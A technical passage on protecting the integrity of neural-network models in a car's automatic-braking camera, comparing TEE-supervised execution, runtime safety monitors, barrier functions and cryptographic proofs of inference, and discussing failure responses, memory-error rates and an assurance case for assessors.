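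Other designs split the model, typically keeping a few layers in the TEE and running the rest outside. They are meant to stop people from copying the model and do little against forged results. Malicious software can replace the values that the outside layers pass to the TEE with values from a picture of an empty road, and the protected layers will then produce the result for an empty road. Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier TrustZone designs and concluded that none of them lets a verifier detect a forged result. A split design also needs inference code in the TEE, and each switch into or out of the TEE takes time.

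The remaining possibility is to run the model outside the TEE and have a small trusted program control its memory, start it and collect the result.

| Arrangement | Secure memory for the test model | Code to trust | Detects a forged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 76 KB | 34,865 lines | Yes |
| Split model | About 39 KB | Includes an inference library | Not in the four designs compared |
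| Outside, under TEE supervision | None | 1,523 lines | Yes |

### How VECODI works

VECODI takes the supervised approach on microcontrollers with one processor core and TrustZone. It relies on secure code being able to relabel memory while the device is running. When the model is idle, its memory is labelled "secure", so ordinary software can't change it. Just before a run, the secure code switches off interrupts and relabels the memory "normal". The inference code then runs with ordinary privileges, so a bug in it can't give access to the keys. Because there is only one core and interrupts are off, no other program can run until the inference finishes.

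In the brake camera, the protocol would have four stages:

1. **Provisioning.** The manufacturer installs the model and a program that contains both the sensor driver and the inference library. On the secure side, it stores a digest of the program and model, its own public key, and a key for decrypting any secret layers.
2. **Authorisation.** The manufacturer signs a token that states who may run the model and how many times. The limit makes it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers to a large number of inputs.
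3. **Isolated execution.** The secure code recomputes the digest, compares it with the stored one and locks the memory. The user then sends a signed request with a new counter value for each run. If the signature, counter and limit are all in order, the secure code starts the program at its fixed entry point. The program reads the sensor and runs the model, and the secure code erases its temporary data afterwards.
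4. **Proof of execution.** The secure code signs a statement that covers the program, the model's identifier, the counter, any public settings and the output. The verifier checks the signature and compares these values with the ones it expects.

Unlike ordinary attestation, a proof of execution shows that the software ran to the end and produced a specific output. If the device resets during a run, the secure code signs nothing. The verifier doesn't need to see the input image, which protects the privacy of people in it.

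Because the program reads the sensor directly, malicious software can't give it an old picture, but an attacker can still do so by connecting a device to the sensor cable.

#### What the evaluation measured

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board whose 110 MHz processor has 512 KB of flash, 192 KB of normal working memory and 64 KB of secure working memory. The model was a 76.375 KB ResNet whose last three layers (38.625 KB) were encrypted.

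VECODI's trusted computing base has 1,523 lines of code, 95.64% fewer than the 34,865 in a design that runs everything on the secure side. Most of the larger design's code belongs to CMSIS-NN, a library of neural-network routines for small Arm processors. VECODI's trusted code stays the same when the manufacturer changes the model or the sensor, so the manufacturer could test it thoroughly once and reuse it. The counts appear to leave out the secure firmware that both designs run on, so the percentage reduction in all trusted code would be smaller.

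The other headline figure, an overhead of 0.83 ms or 0.07%, excludes the 230.38 ms needed to sign the proof, on the grounds that the fully secure design used for comparison would have to sign its output too. That design didn't fit in secure memory, so the researchers moved it to the normal side and timed it there. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 1,160.93 ms, compared with 1,161.76 ms for VECODI. The difference covers relabelling the memory and cleaning up afterwards. With the signature, a VECODI run takes about 1.39 seconds, 20% longer than without it.

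VECODI also uses less memory than the fully secure design, which needs an encrypted copy of the whole model in flash and a decrypted copy in secure memory. VECODI decrypts only the last three layers, into normal working memory, and reads the others directly from flash. A manufacturer that didn't mind people reading the weights could leave them all unencrypted and avoid the second copy.

The researchers tried once each to read the protected weights, overwrite the code, replay a request, exceed the limit and use a false identifier, and the board blocked every attempt. This confirms that the mechanisms work, but five or so attempts by the designers are weak evidence that the board would stop a determined attacker.

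#### Could the brake controller check the proofs?

Kiri and colleagues allow the same party to request a result and verify it, so in principle the brake controller could send the camera a counter value for each picture and check the proof that comes back.

Signatures would be too slow on hardware like the test board, because the camera takes seven pictures in the 230 ms that signing takes. The researchers suggest shared secret keys as a faster alternative, but they object that a verifier with the key could forge proofs. That hardly matters here, because the verifier is the brake controller, which could misuse the brakes without forging anything if it were compromised. The camera and the brake controller already share a MAC key that could be used for this.

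Other parts of VECODI suit the camera less well. At 30 pictures a second, a limit of one million runs would last just over nine hours, after which automatic braking would stop working. The manufacturer would have to set the limit far higher or leave it out. VECODI also keeps interrupts off throughout each run, so the processor on the test board couldn't respond to anything else for about a second. The researchers cite earlier work that permits interrupts, but they haven't added it.

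VECODI's assumption of a single core is the hardest part to transfer to the camera. A chip fast enough for the camera's model probably has several cores and an accelerator, and malicious software on another core could alter the weights while their memory has the "normal" label. A designer would also have to confirm that the hardware blocks direct memory access during the run, because the paper's explanation of how VECODI blocks it relies mainly on the "secure" label, which is off then. VECODI therefore looks like a good fit for a small industrial sensor. The camera could use the same kind of proof but would need another way to isolate the program.

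VECODI's threat model also excludes fault injection, side channels, invasive changes to the hardware and denial of service. Fault injection is the most worrying omission for a car, because researchers took over Tesla's Autopilot computer with a voltage glitch. VECODI checks the model's digest when it locks the memory and not before each run, so a proof can't reveal a weight that a bit flip changes later. The camera would still need to keep checking its memory while it runs.

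Malicious software can easily deny service by not starting the model. The brake controller then receives no proof and has to treat its absence as a failure.

### Evidence that an action is safe

A proof of execution would still be valid if the approved model had failed to detect a child in heavy rain. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes evidence about the road ahead rather than about the program that analyzed it.

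In their design, the main controller can't act on its own. It sends a small monitor a proposed action, such as "continue at this speed", with sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings, so the controller can choose which ones to send but can't invent any. The monitor checks the evidence and either passes the action on or replaces it with a safer one. The researchers call the proposed action and its readings a certificate, which covers a single action and is unrelated to the reference certificate for a release.

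Their main example uses lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. Each reflection shows that the path to that point was clear. To continue ahead, the controller has to send points that satisfy three conditions:

- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach both edges of the lane, as well as the top and bottom of the area the car needs.
- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

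The third condition works because of how points are spaced on a line. If the first and last points are within a distance δ of the two ends, and no gap between neighbours is larger than δ, then any stretch longer than δ contains at least one point. If the limits are 20 cm horizontally and 30 cm vertically, for example, any object wider and taller than that within the stopping distance would have blocked at least one beam, and the reflection would have come from too close.

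This division of work helps in snow. The controller needs complicated software to identify and remove reflections from snowflakes, but the monitor can work without information about how the controller classified them. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its points, this leaves a hole in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the action.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through confetti when the way was clear, and blocked it when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and was short enough for the researchers to prove it correct by hand.

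The prototype didn't sign the lidar points, but the researchers measured how long this would take. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a shared secret key, 18.1 ms with Ed25519 (a fast public-key method) and 506.1 ms with RSA. The sensor and monitor would therefore probably share a key.

A real system would need two further protections. The certificate has no field for a time or counter, so malicious software could reuse signed points from an empty road. The certificate also contains the permitted gaps and the stopping distance, so a malicious controller could set a permitted gap of 100 metres. The monitor should take these values from its own protected storage.

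The two kinds of evidence give different answers in many situations:

| Situation | Proof of execution | Certified Control with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software invents a result | Fails | Fails, if the sensor signs its data |
| The approved model misses a pedestrian close ahead | Passes | Fails |
| The approved model misses a very thin pole | Passes | May pass |
| A paper bag lies on a clear road | Passes | May fail |
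| An unapproved model correctly finds the road clear | Fails | Passes |

A car could use both the lidar monitor, which catches dangerous mistakes whatever their cause, and the proof of execution, which exposes an unapproved model before it makes such a mistake.

Certified Control is hard to apply to a car that has only the brake camera. Part of a signed picture can support the claim that there is a pedestrian, but no small set of pixels proves that nobody is there. Jackson and colleagues did design a camera certificate for lane markings. Its monitor checks that the two proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed picture. On recorded drives, it caught several mistakes by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers had not formally verified this monitor.

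With this design, some software faults also cause unnecessary interventions. If a bug stops the controller from sending good evidence, the monitor blocks the action even when the road is clear. The researchers accept this in general but acknowledge that it is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

### Barrier functions

Some control systems can check an action against a mathematical certificate that the designers prepared in advance. A common type is the barrier function, which gives each state of the system a number B(x). Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, list three conditions:

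1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes, and α is a function that increases with B and equals zero when B does. The third condition lets B fall quickly while it is large but stops it from falling once it reaches zero. A system that starts with B at or above zero therefore never enters an unsafe state.

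For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, a simple choice is

B = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. B is the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 50 km/h with a = 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, B is 26.2 metres. Without braking, B falls by 13.9 metres every second. If the designer chooses α(B) = B, with time in seconds, the car may continue for now because 26.2 is more than 13.9. At 20 metres, B is only 6.2, and the car has to brake at 3.9 m/s² or more to satisfy the condition.

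Few systems have such a simple formula, so researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function. They then have to prove that the network meets the conditions in every possible state, which quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. For a simulated satellite approaching another, a verification tool took 50 seconds to check a network with two layers of 8 neurons. It hadn't finished checking a network with eight layers of 16 neurons after two hours.

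Henzinger and colleagues check the conditions during operation instead. At each step, their monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time. It checks the barrier function only if that region includes an unsafe state, and only along the nearby part of the boundary where B = 0. The networks use a simple type of neuron that makes them linear within small regions, so each check involves only linear inequalities. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, but it needs a model of how the satellite moves and the limits on its thrust.

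The checks took less than 16 ms per step on average, in a system that chose a new action every 100 ms. This average is encouraging, but the guarantee holds only if every check finishes before its deadline. Checks take longest near the boundary, where a late warning does the most harm. For the network that the verification tool could not handle, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead.

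The paper doesn't discuss tampering, but a barrier function needs the same protection as the model. If someone changes a from 7 to 70 in the car example, the calculated stopping distance drops from 13.8 to 1.4 metres. With a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, B becomes 3.6 instead of −8.8, and the monitor accepts the situation even though the car can no longer stop in time. When the barrier function is a neural network, a flipped weight could have the same effect. The reference certificate should therefore list digests of the barrier function, the motion model, the input limits and the monitor's look-ahead time.

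### Cryptographic proofs of inference

All the methods so far depend on trusted hardware in the device. A cryptographic proof of inference avoids this by showing mathematically that an output came from running a particular model on a particular input. The device turns the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights.

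Producing the proof is extremely slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual cost at 1,000 times that of the calculation itself, or more. Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, who studied such proofs for cars, collected times from earlier work. The table adds the times that both teams measured themselves:

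| System | What it proves | Time to produce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| vCNN | Full run of an image network | Up to 8 hours | Hasan and colleagues, on earlier work |
| zkCNN | Full run of VGG16, an image classifier | 20–30 s | Hasan and colleagues, on earlier work |
| ZKML | Full run of a model | 52.9 s | Hasan and colleagues, on earlier work |
| zkLLM | Full run of Llama-2-7B, a language model | 388.3 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
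| Sampling | Spot checks on Llama-2-7B | About 6 ms | Anchuri and colleagues |
| Hermes' Seal | A safety rule applied to the outputs | 8 ms | Hasan and colleagues |

The brake camera has 33 ms for each picture. The fastest full proof of an image network takes about 600 times as long, and a car at 50 km/h would travel some 280 metres before the proof was ready. The first three times come from papers published between 2021 and 2024, so newer systems may be faster, but they would have to close this gap on much weaker hardware. Full proofs make more sense for investigating a recorded decision after a crash.

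The two fast methods prove much less. With Hermes' Seal, a car can prove to others nearby that it is far enough from a stop sign to brake safely, without revealing its exact speed or position. The 8 ms, measured on a computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4070, covers a short calculation on the perception system's outputs, not the neural network. Malicious software could make up the outputs and still obtain a valid proof. The rule also returns "safe" when the detection score is below the threshold, so a car that has failed to recognise the sign can prove that it is safe. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show the model ran on real sensor data, and suggest adding a proof of execution from a TEE.

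Anchuri and colleagues designed their sampling method to audit cloud services. The server commits to all the model's intermediate values with a hash tree. The client then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and checks one neuron in each layer. If the server ran a substantially different model, the values along the path should not fit the approved weights. The researchers tried to construct false values for a version of Llama-2-7B, and none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks, but they have no proof that a cleverer attack would fail.

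This approach is well suited to catching a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is poor at finding a small change. If someone alters one weight in a layer with 64 channels, only the values in one channel will disagree with the approved weights, and a random path has about a 1 in 64 chance of passing through that channel. The brake controller would have to check about 44 paths for a 50% chance of finding the change. At one path per picture, that takes 1.5 seconds, which is longer than hashing the whole model on a vehicle HSM. The proofs are also large, at about 3.4 MB each for Llama-2-7B, though a smaller network would have smaller proofs.

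Even a full proof does not show where the picture came from. An attacker could run the approved model on a stored picture of an empty road and send the brake controller a valid proof of "no detections". To prevent this, the image sensor would have to sign each picture together with a counter, and the proof would have to show that the model used that signed picture.

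## Responding when a check fails

The safest response to a failed check depends on what the car is doing at the time. Security designs tend to stop the system. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) describes an accelerator that keeps one combined tag for everything a layer writes to memory and another for everything the chip later reads back. If the tags don't match, someone has changed the data, and the system reboots.

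A server loses some computing time when it reboots. But a reboot could do harm in health care and autonomous driving, which Shrivastava and Sarangi list among the expected uses of AI chips. If a ventilator's computer takes 30 seconds to restart, the patient may miss several breaths. An aircraft that loses a control function during landing can't wait for it to come back. Seculator is a simulated design, so a manufacturer could keep its detection method and replace the reboot with a response that suits the device.

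### Choosing a response

The brake camera is an easy case because a driver is already in control. If the camera shuts down, the car is no worse than an older car without automatic braking. To make the choice harder, suppose the same camera also steers the car on motorways in an automated mode. These would be reasonable responses:

| Failure | Refuse to start | Controlled stop | Fallback model | Simpler function without learning | Handover to the driver |
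|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails at start-up | Automated mode only | No, the car is parked | Yes, after its own check | Radar braking, if the fallback model fails too | Driver steers for the whole journey |
| Model fails during a journey | Automated mode, at the next start, if repair fails | Only if the driver doesn't take over | Yes, at once | If the fallback model fails too | Yes, while the fallback steers |
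| HSM doesn't answer | Automated mode only, after a retry | Only if the driver doesn't take over | Only if it uses another HSM | Yes, with its own key | Yes |
| Certificate is past its installation date | No | No | No | No | No, but show a reminder |
| Update fails | No | No, the car updates only when parked | Previous release, if the version counter allows it | If the counter rules that release out | Driver steers if no approved release is left |

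The car should still start whichever check fails, because a driver stranded at night by a faulty camera may be in more danger than one who drives home without automatic braking.

Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in that time. The fallback therefore has to steer until the driver takes over, and stop the car if the driver doesn't. A ventilator can sound an alarm for a nurse, but it has to keep the patient breathing until the nurse arrives, perhaps at a fixed rate and pressure that a doctor set in advance.

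A simple function also has limits. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of emergency braking. A laser sensor can measure the distance to an object but can't tell a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. Stopping for everything would make the system much less useful. A radar fallback for the brake camera would have the same problem, so it might brake only for objects directly ahead and limit the car's speed in automated mode.

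### Blocking commands outside the main processor

The easiest way to enforce a response is with a flag. After each check, the main processor sets a variable called "model_ok" to 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and the program that controls the brakes reads it before sending commands. Malicious software on the same processor can set the variable to 1. The flag can also go out of date if the checking program crashes after a successful check, because the 1 then stays in memory for the rest of the journey.

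A separate controller should decide instead, and it should need repeated approval. Let t be the time since the last valid approval and L the time for which an approval lasts. The controller passes commands to the actuator only while

t ≤ L.

For the brake camera, the brake controller can do this job. The MAC and counter on each camera message serve as the approval, which ends when the HSM disables the key. Messages arrive every 33 ms, so with L = 100 ms the brake controller can tolerate two missing messages before it switches to the radar. It immediately rejects a message with a wrong MAC.

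The HSM could also send a "stop" message after a failed check to make the switch faster. The design shouldn't rely on this message, because an attacker on the link could block it. Blocking approvals only makes them expire. Engineers have to add L to the worst-case delay they calculated for the check itself. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres in 100 ms.

Blocking the command is enough for automatic braking, because the system doesn't brake without a command. A steering system must keep the car in its lane, so its controller needs a second source of commands to switch to.

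Some designs check commands inside a TEE. Contego-TEE, described in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019), does this with TrustZone. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) proposes checking only some commands to reduce the number of switches into the TEE, and uses game theory in the design. With only 30 messages a second, the brake controller can check them all, and it should, because one false command at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

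### When the HSM doesn't answer

An HSM can stop responding because its firmware has crashed, its supply voltage has dropped or malicious software is flooding it with requests. A missing response doesn't show whether the model is intact, but the brake controller still has to stop accepting camera commands. Otherwise, an attacker could get around every check by crashing the HSM.

Waiting until a few messages in a row are missing prevents most false alarms. One million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, produce 43.2 trillion messages a year at 30 messages a second. If one in a billion arrives late, that is 43,200 late messages a year. A controller that switched to the radar after each one would trouble thousands of drivers for no reason. Isolated delays will hardly ever cause three missing messages in a row, but a crashed HSM always will.

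The camera can then try to restart the HSM, but on some chips this may also reset everything else. If the radar can cover the rest of the journey, it is better to wait and restart at the end. The radar needs its own key in a different HSM, or it will stop sending data when the camera does.

### Making sure the response runs

The controller that switches to the fallback is also a computer, and malicious software on it could prevent the switch. Most trust anchors can't stop this. They can prove what a device did, but malicious software on the device can ignore any request to act.

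*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes a trust anchor that forces a chosen piece of trusted code to run when triggered by an event, such as a timer, a network message or a sensor signal. A small circuit beside the processor monitors the current instruction's address, the interrupt settings and any writes to memory. If other software tries to change the trigger, alter the trusted code or switch off interrupts, the circuit resets the chip. After every reset, the trusted code runs first, with interrupts and direct memory access off, so nothing can interrupt it.

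One of their prototypes is a temperature sensor that has to sound an alarm above a set limit, even when malicious software controls everything outside the trusted code. Another runs a safety task at regular intervals, and the brake controller could use it to check every 10 ms whether the last approval has expired.

The researchers built GAROTA on an MSP430, a very small microcontroller. GAROTA's circuit increased the chip's logic by 2.3% and its registers by 4.8%. The researchers also reserved 2 KB of memory for the trusted code. They produced computer-checked proofs that the circuit enforces its rules, but the proofs don't cover the trusted code, which the device's designer has to get right.

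GAROTA guarantees that its trusted code will run eventually, but brakes must respond by a deadline. Malicious software can also keep resetting the chip. As Aliaj and colleagues point out, this gives an attacker nothing new, because software on such chips can always cause a reset. But in a brake controller, everything outside the trusted code would stop working during the resets, so ordinary braking has to be part of the trusted code or run on another chip. A later design, *ACFA* (2023), adds an interrupt that only its own hardware controls, which guarantees that repair code runs after the device reports suspicious program behaviour.

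Larger processors have a similar problem because their TEEs usually protect secrets and data but don't guarantee processor time. RT-TEE, a real-time TEE for TrustZone, guarantees it. According to *Demo: Real-time System Availability for Cyber-physical Systems using ARM TrustZone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), RT-TEE needs hardware that provides isolation of memory and devices, a secure timer, and a clock that nobody can change. The timer takes the processor back from untrusted software when its turn ends. A trusted scheduler divides the time between the secure and normal sides, while the more complicated scheduler for ordinary programs stays outside the trusted code. RT-TEE also limits which device settings ordinary programs can change and how long they can occupy a device.

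The RT-TEE demonstration used a simulated drone and an attack that no digest check could detect. The attacker halved the processor's clock frequency, so the navigation software no longer finished on time. With an ordinary trusted execution environment (TEE), the drone strayed more than 3 metres off its route and hit machinery. RT-TEE blocked the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its route.

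If a TEE hashes 25 MB without allowing interrupts, the operating system may miss clock ticks and run its other tasks late. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with this problem in real-time operating systems. The camera can avoid most of this problem by hashing one 4 KB block at a time.

### Keeping the fallback independent

The QCar switches to a backup module that its designers have already verified, and returns to the main model as soon as the digests match again. A backup like this helps only if the original fault or attack hasn't affected it too. The likeliest shared parts are:

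- Memory: if both models sit in the same memory chip, one Rowhammer attack can damage both.
- Keys: if both sign their messages with the same key, disabling it silences both, and a thief who steals it can imitate both.
- Code: if both use the same inference library, altering that library changes the results of both.
- Training data: if someone has planted a backdoor in shared training data, the same trigger may work on both models.

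In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built a fallback that avoids some of these problems. They used a hypervisor, a small program that runs below the operating systems, to divide one chip into two isolated parts. One part runs Linux and the neural network. The other runs a small real-time operating system, a simple controller and a safety monitor, and only this part can read the sensors and drive the motor. An attacker who takes over Linux can send bad commands but can't reach the motor directly.

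The design was tested on a rover and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Every 2 ms, the monitor checks that the network has sent a fresh command. It also computes a number from the pendulum's position and speed, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the number reaches 1, and switches back to the network only when the number has fallen to 0.1.

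This gap between the two limits stops the system from switching back and forth. The brake camera needs something similar, because a model that fails, recovers and fails again every few seconds would be worse than a steady fallback. The camera could, for example, return to the main model only after ten successful checks.

The pendulum's timing margin was small. In 10,000 measurements, a command took up to 3.976 ms to pass through the network and back, against a limit of 4 ms. If the researchers timed every cycle, those measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation. A late command isn't dangerous here because it triggers a switch to the simple controller, but frequent late commands would make the network useless.

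The two parts still share a power supply, a clock and probably the external memory chips, so a voltage glitch like the one used on Tesla's computer could disturb both. A radar with its own chip would be a safer fallback for the car, although it costs more. The camera could still keep a smaller model as a first fallback. The AURIX HSM can check a 5 MB model in 0.13 seconds, and the camera should run this check regularly, even while the main model is working, to find faults in the fallback before the car needs it.

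### How often memory errors would cause an alarm

A digest can fail to match because of an ordinary memory error. Suppose bits flip at a rate of 1 per billion hours for every megabit of memory. The camera's model has 200 megabits, so one million cars driven 400 hours a year would have

200 × 1,000,000 × 400 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 80 flips a year.

Measured rates can be far higher. Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, analysed two years of logs from MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona with more than 25,000 memory modules. Over 2,000 billion megabyte-hours, its error correction repaired 4.5 million errors and failed to repair 71. At the same rates, the fleet's models, which use 10 billion megabyte-hours a year, would have 22,500 corrected errors and 0.4 uncorrected ones annually.

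These errors don't come from 22,500 different cars. In most hours the supercomputer logged fewer than 100 errors, but in a few it logged about 10,000, and a single failing chip can produce a great many. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, counted faults instead, so a bad cell counts once however many errors it causes. They found 72 faults per billion hours for each memory chip from one maker and 96 for the other. The table assumes that each camera has one such chip:

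| Rate used | Expected in one million cars a year |
|---|---|
| Assumed: 1 flip per billion hours per megabit | 80 flips in the model |
| Boixaderas and colleagues, corrected errors | 22,500 errors in the model |
| Boixaderas and colleagues, uncorrected errors | 0.4 errors in the model |
| Beigi and colleagues, all faults | 29 to 39, anywhere in the chip |
| Beigi and colleagues, faults that simple ECC can't correct | 7 to 9, anywhere in the chip |

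All the measured rates come from server memory, and memory in a car gets hotter and shakes more. Boixaderas and colleagues also studied a prototype computer with no error correction and LPDDR3, a low-power memory closer to what a camera might use. It logged 25 million errors in only 135 million megabyte-hours. At that rate, every car would have nearly five errors an hour in its model. But the test program read the same memory repeatedly, so one stuck cell could add an error on each pass, which makes the figure a poor guide to healthy memory. A manufacturer would have to measure the chips it plans to use.

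These figures suggest that ordinary memory faults would rarely make a digest check fail in memory with error correction, so a software bug, a bad update or an attack is a serious possibility when a check does fail. Without error correction, harmless failures could be common enough that the camera has to repair itself, because sending thousands of cars to a workshop every year would be expensive and drivers would learn to ignore the warning.

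Unexplained errors may have causes other than cosmic rays. Boixaderas and colleagues found no sign that cosmic rays affected either computer they studied, both about 100 metres above sea level. SRAM may behave differently. According to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025), neutrons are the main cause of radiation-induced bit flips in SRAM at ground level, and one particle can flip several cells at once.

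### Correcting, retrying and reloading

Error correction (ECC) is the least disruptive repair because it fixes data before the model uses it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion hours for an unprotected SRAM, and a thousandfold reduction with ECC. If each camera had one such memory, ECC would cut the fleet's errors from 20,000 a year to 20. Chipkill, a method used in servers, can correct every error from one faulty chip, and it left no uncorrectable faults in the data from Beigi and colleagues. But it spreads data over many chips, so a camera with only one or two can't use it.

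When a block of the model still fails its check, the camera could respond like this:

1. Hold back its detections and let the radar take over.
2. Read and hash the 4 KB block again, which takes the AURIX HSM about 0.1 ms. If the digest now matches, the error happened during reading.
3. If it still doesn't match, copy the block from storage and check the new copy.
4. If the same block fails again later, put it at a different memory address.
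5. After three failures in one journey, use the fallback until the next start.

The fourth step matters because many faults return. Beigi and colleagues classified only 28% to 39% of faults as probably temporary. The rest were intermittent or potentially permanent, so a fresh copy at the same address could soon be wrong again.

Repairing one block should take much less than the 33 ms between pictures, so the driver might never notice. But the camera may have used the altered block for up to 0.65 seconds before the check found it. If the car is already braking because of a picture from that period, the brake controller should compare the camera's detection with the radar data and release the brakes gradually if the radar finds nothing.

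If the copy in storage is also wrong, reloading it won't help. The camera then has to load its previous release or the fallback model, and the failure has to be reported to the manufacturer.

### Attackers who want the check to fail

Making a check fail is much easier than making the model give a specific wrong answer. An attacker who wants the camera to miss pedestrians has to flip particular bits, but flipping any one of the model's 200 million bits changes its digest and makes the check fail. Malicious software could also overwrite the settings file in memory every second, flood the HSM with requests, or block its messages to the brakes.

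An attacker who can alter a model's weights can make its integrity check fail on purpose. If the only response is to switch off the camera, this gives the attacker little extra power over a single car, because software that can alter the weights can usually stop the camera's program as well. Stronger responses are more dangerous. If a failed check makes the car stop on the motorway, an attacker who reaches 100,000 cars through a software flaw can stop them all at once. A failed check alone should therefore never cause hard braking, and the car should make a controlled stop only when the fallback can't continue and the driver doesn't respond.

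Permanent responses, such as SILK's key lock, are risky for the same reason. A limit that resets after a full check at the next start lets the car recover once the attack has ended. But the attacker can repeat the attack on every journey, so the fallback has to be good enough for weeks of driving, until a technician finds the cause.

An attacker might also force a switch to the fallback model to exploit its flaws. If the smaller model misses cyclists at night, causing a few failed checks has the same effect as reinstalling an old release with that flaw. The manufacturer should test and update the fallback as carefully as the main model, and the version counter should cover both.

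Signed failure reports would help the manufacturer recognise an attack on the fleet. Even 22,500 failures a year across one million cars would average 2.6 an hour. If 500 cars report failures within an hour, the cause is probably an attack or a faulty release, and the manufacturer can pause updates while it investigates.

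## Showing an assessor that the design works

Before the brake camera goes on sale, an assessor outside the design team has to judge whether its checks work. For a car, the assessor is an approval authority or a technical service, which is a test organisation that works for the authority. The engineers can hand over thousands of pages of test results and certificates, but the assessor first needs to know what these documents are meant to show.

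In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend organising this material as an assurance case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues want assurance cases to put more emphasis on reasoning and evidence.

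### The claim and its parts

For the brake camera, the main claim could be:

*No unapproved model controls the brakes for longer than 0.5 seconds.*

An assessor needs a testable definition of "unapproved". Here it means any combination of weights, settings and inference code that does not match any release the manufacturer signed for that car, or any release numbered below the camera's version counter.

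The 0.5 seconds is the fault-tolerant time interval assumed earlier for this camera. Block-by-block checks at 100 MB/s take at most 0.252 seconds to find a change and respond, and the last approval expires up to 0.1 seconds later, for a total of at most 0.352 seconds. With the slower AURIX HSM, the total would be 0.752 seconds, which exceeds the interval, so the assessor should reject the claim regardless of the test results.

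The main claim depends on six smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer signs only releases it has tested | Signing records; matching digests from two computers | Nobody has stolen the key; the two signers don't collude |
| The camera loads only a current release signed for this car | Start-up tests; review of the boot code | The factory burned in the right root key digest |
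| The camera runs the same copy of the weights that it checks | Memory map; IOMMU settings; tests that alter memory | The accelerator keeps no unchecked copy |
| The camera finds a change and responds within 0.252 s | Timing measurements under full load | Nobody can slow the clock |
| Only output from the checked model gets a valid MAC | Tests with forged output; review of the TEE code | The TEE keeps other software out |
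| The brake controller rejects the camera within another 0.1 s and switches to the radar | Tests that silence the HSM | The radar still works when the camera fails |

All six have to be true for the main claim to hold. If the assessor is 95% confident in each one, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 × 5% = 30%, so the main claim may deserve only 70% confidence.

The assumptions need as much attention as the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming that failures are independent, and recommend using experimental data where possible. Suppose the camera and the radar each fail on one journey in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one journey in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's failures come from a power supply it shares with the radar, both fail on about one journey in 10,000, 100 times as often.

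The layout is familiar in safety engineering. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with one channel that does the work and separate test equipment that can switch everything to a safe state. In this layout, a fault in part of the input side, such as a false picture, can still cause dangerous behaviour, and the main claim doesn't cover such faults.

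### The test plan

The engineers can test most of the sub-claims by attacking the camera themselves:

| Test | How to do it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one weight bit | Flip a bit in the stored model file and restart | Digests differ; the key for brake messages stays locked; the fallback takes over |
| Change a threshold | Raise it from 0.5 to 0.95 in the settings file | Same as above |
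| Install an old signed release | Offer release 11 when the counter is at 12 | The camera refuses it despite its valid signature |
| Mix valid parts | Combine the release 14 model with the release 13 settings | The camera refuses the combination |
| Alter memory after loading | Flip a bit of the running model at a chosen moment | The brake controller accepts no output from the altered model after 0.352 s |
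| Disconnect the HSM | Halt its firmware or block its replies | The brake controller stops accepting the camera within 0.1 s and uses the radar |
| Expire the certificate | Move the date past the last date for installation | The installed release keeps running with a reminder; the camera refuses to install that release again |
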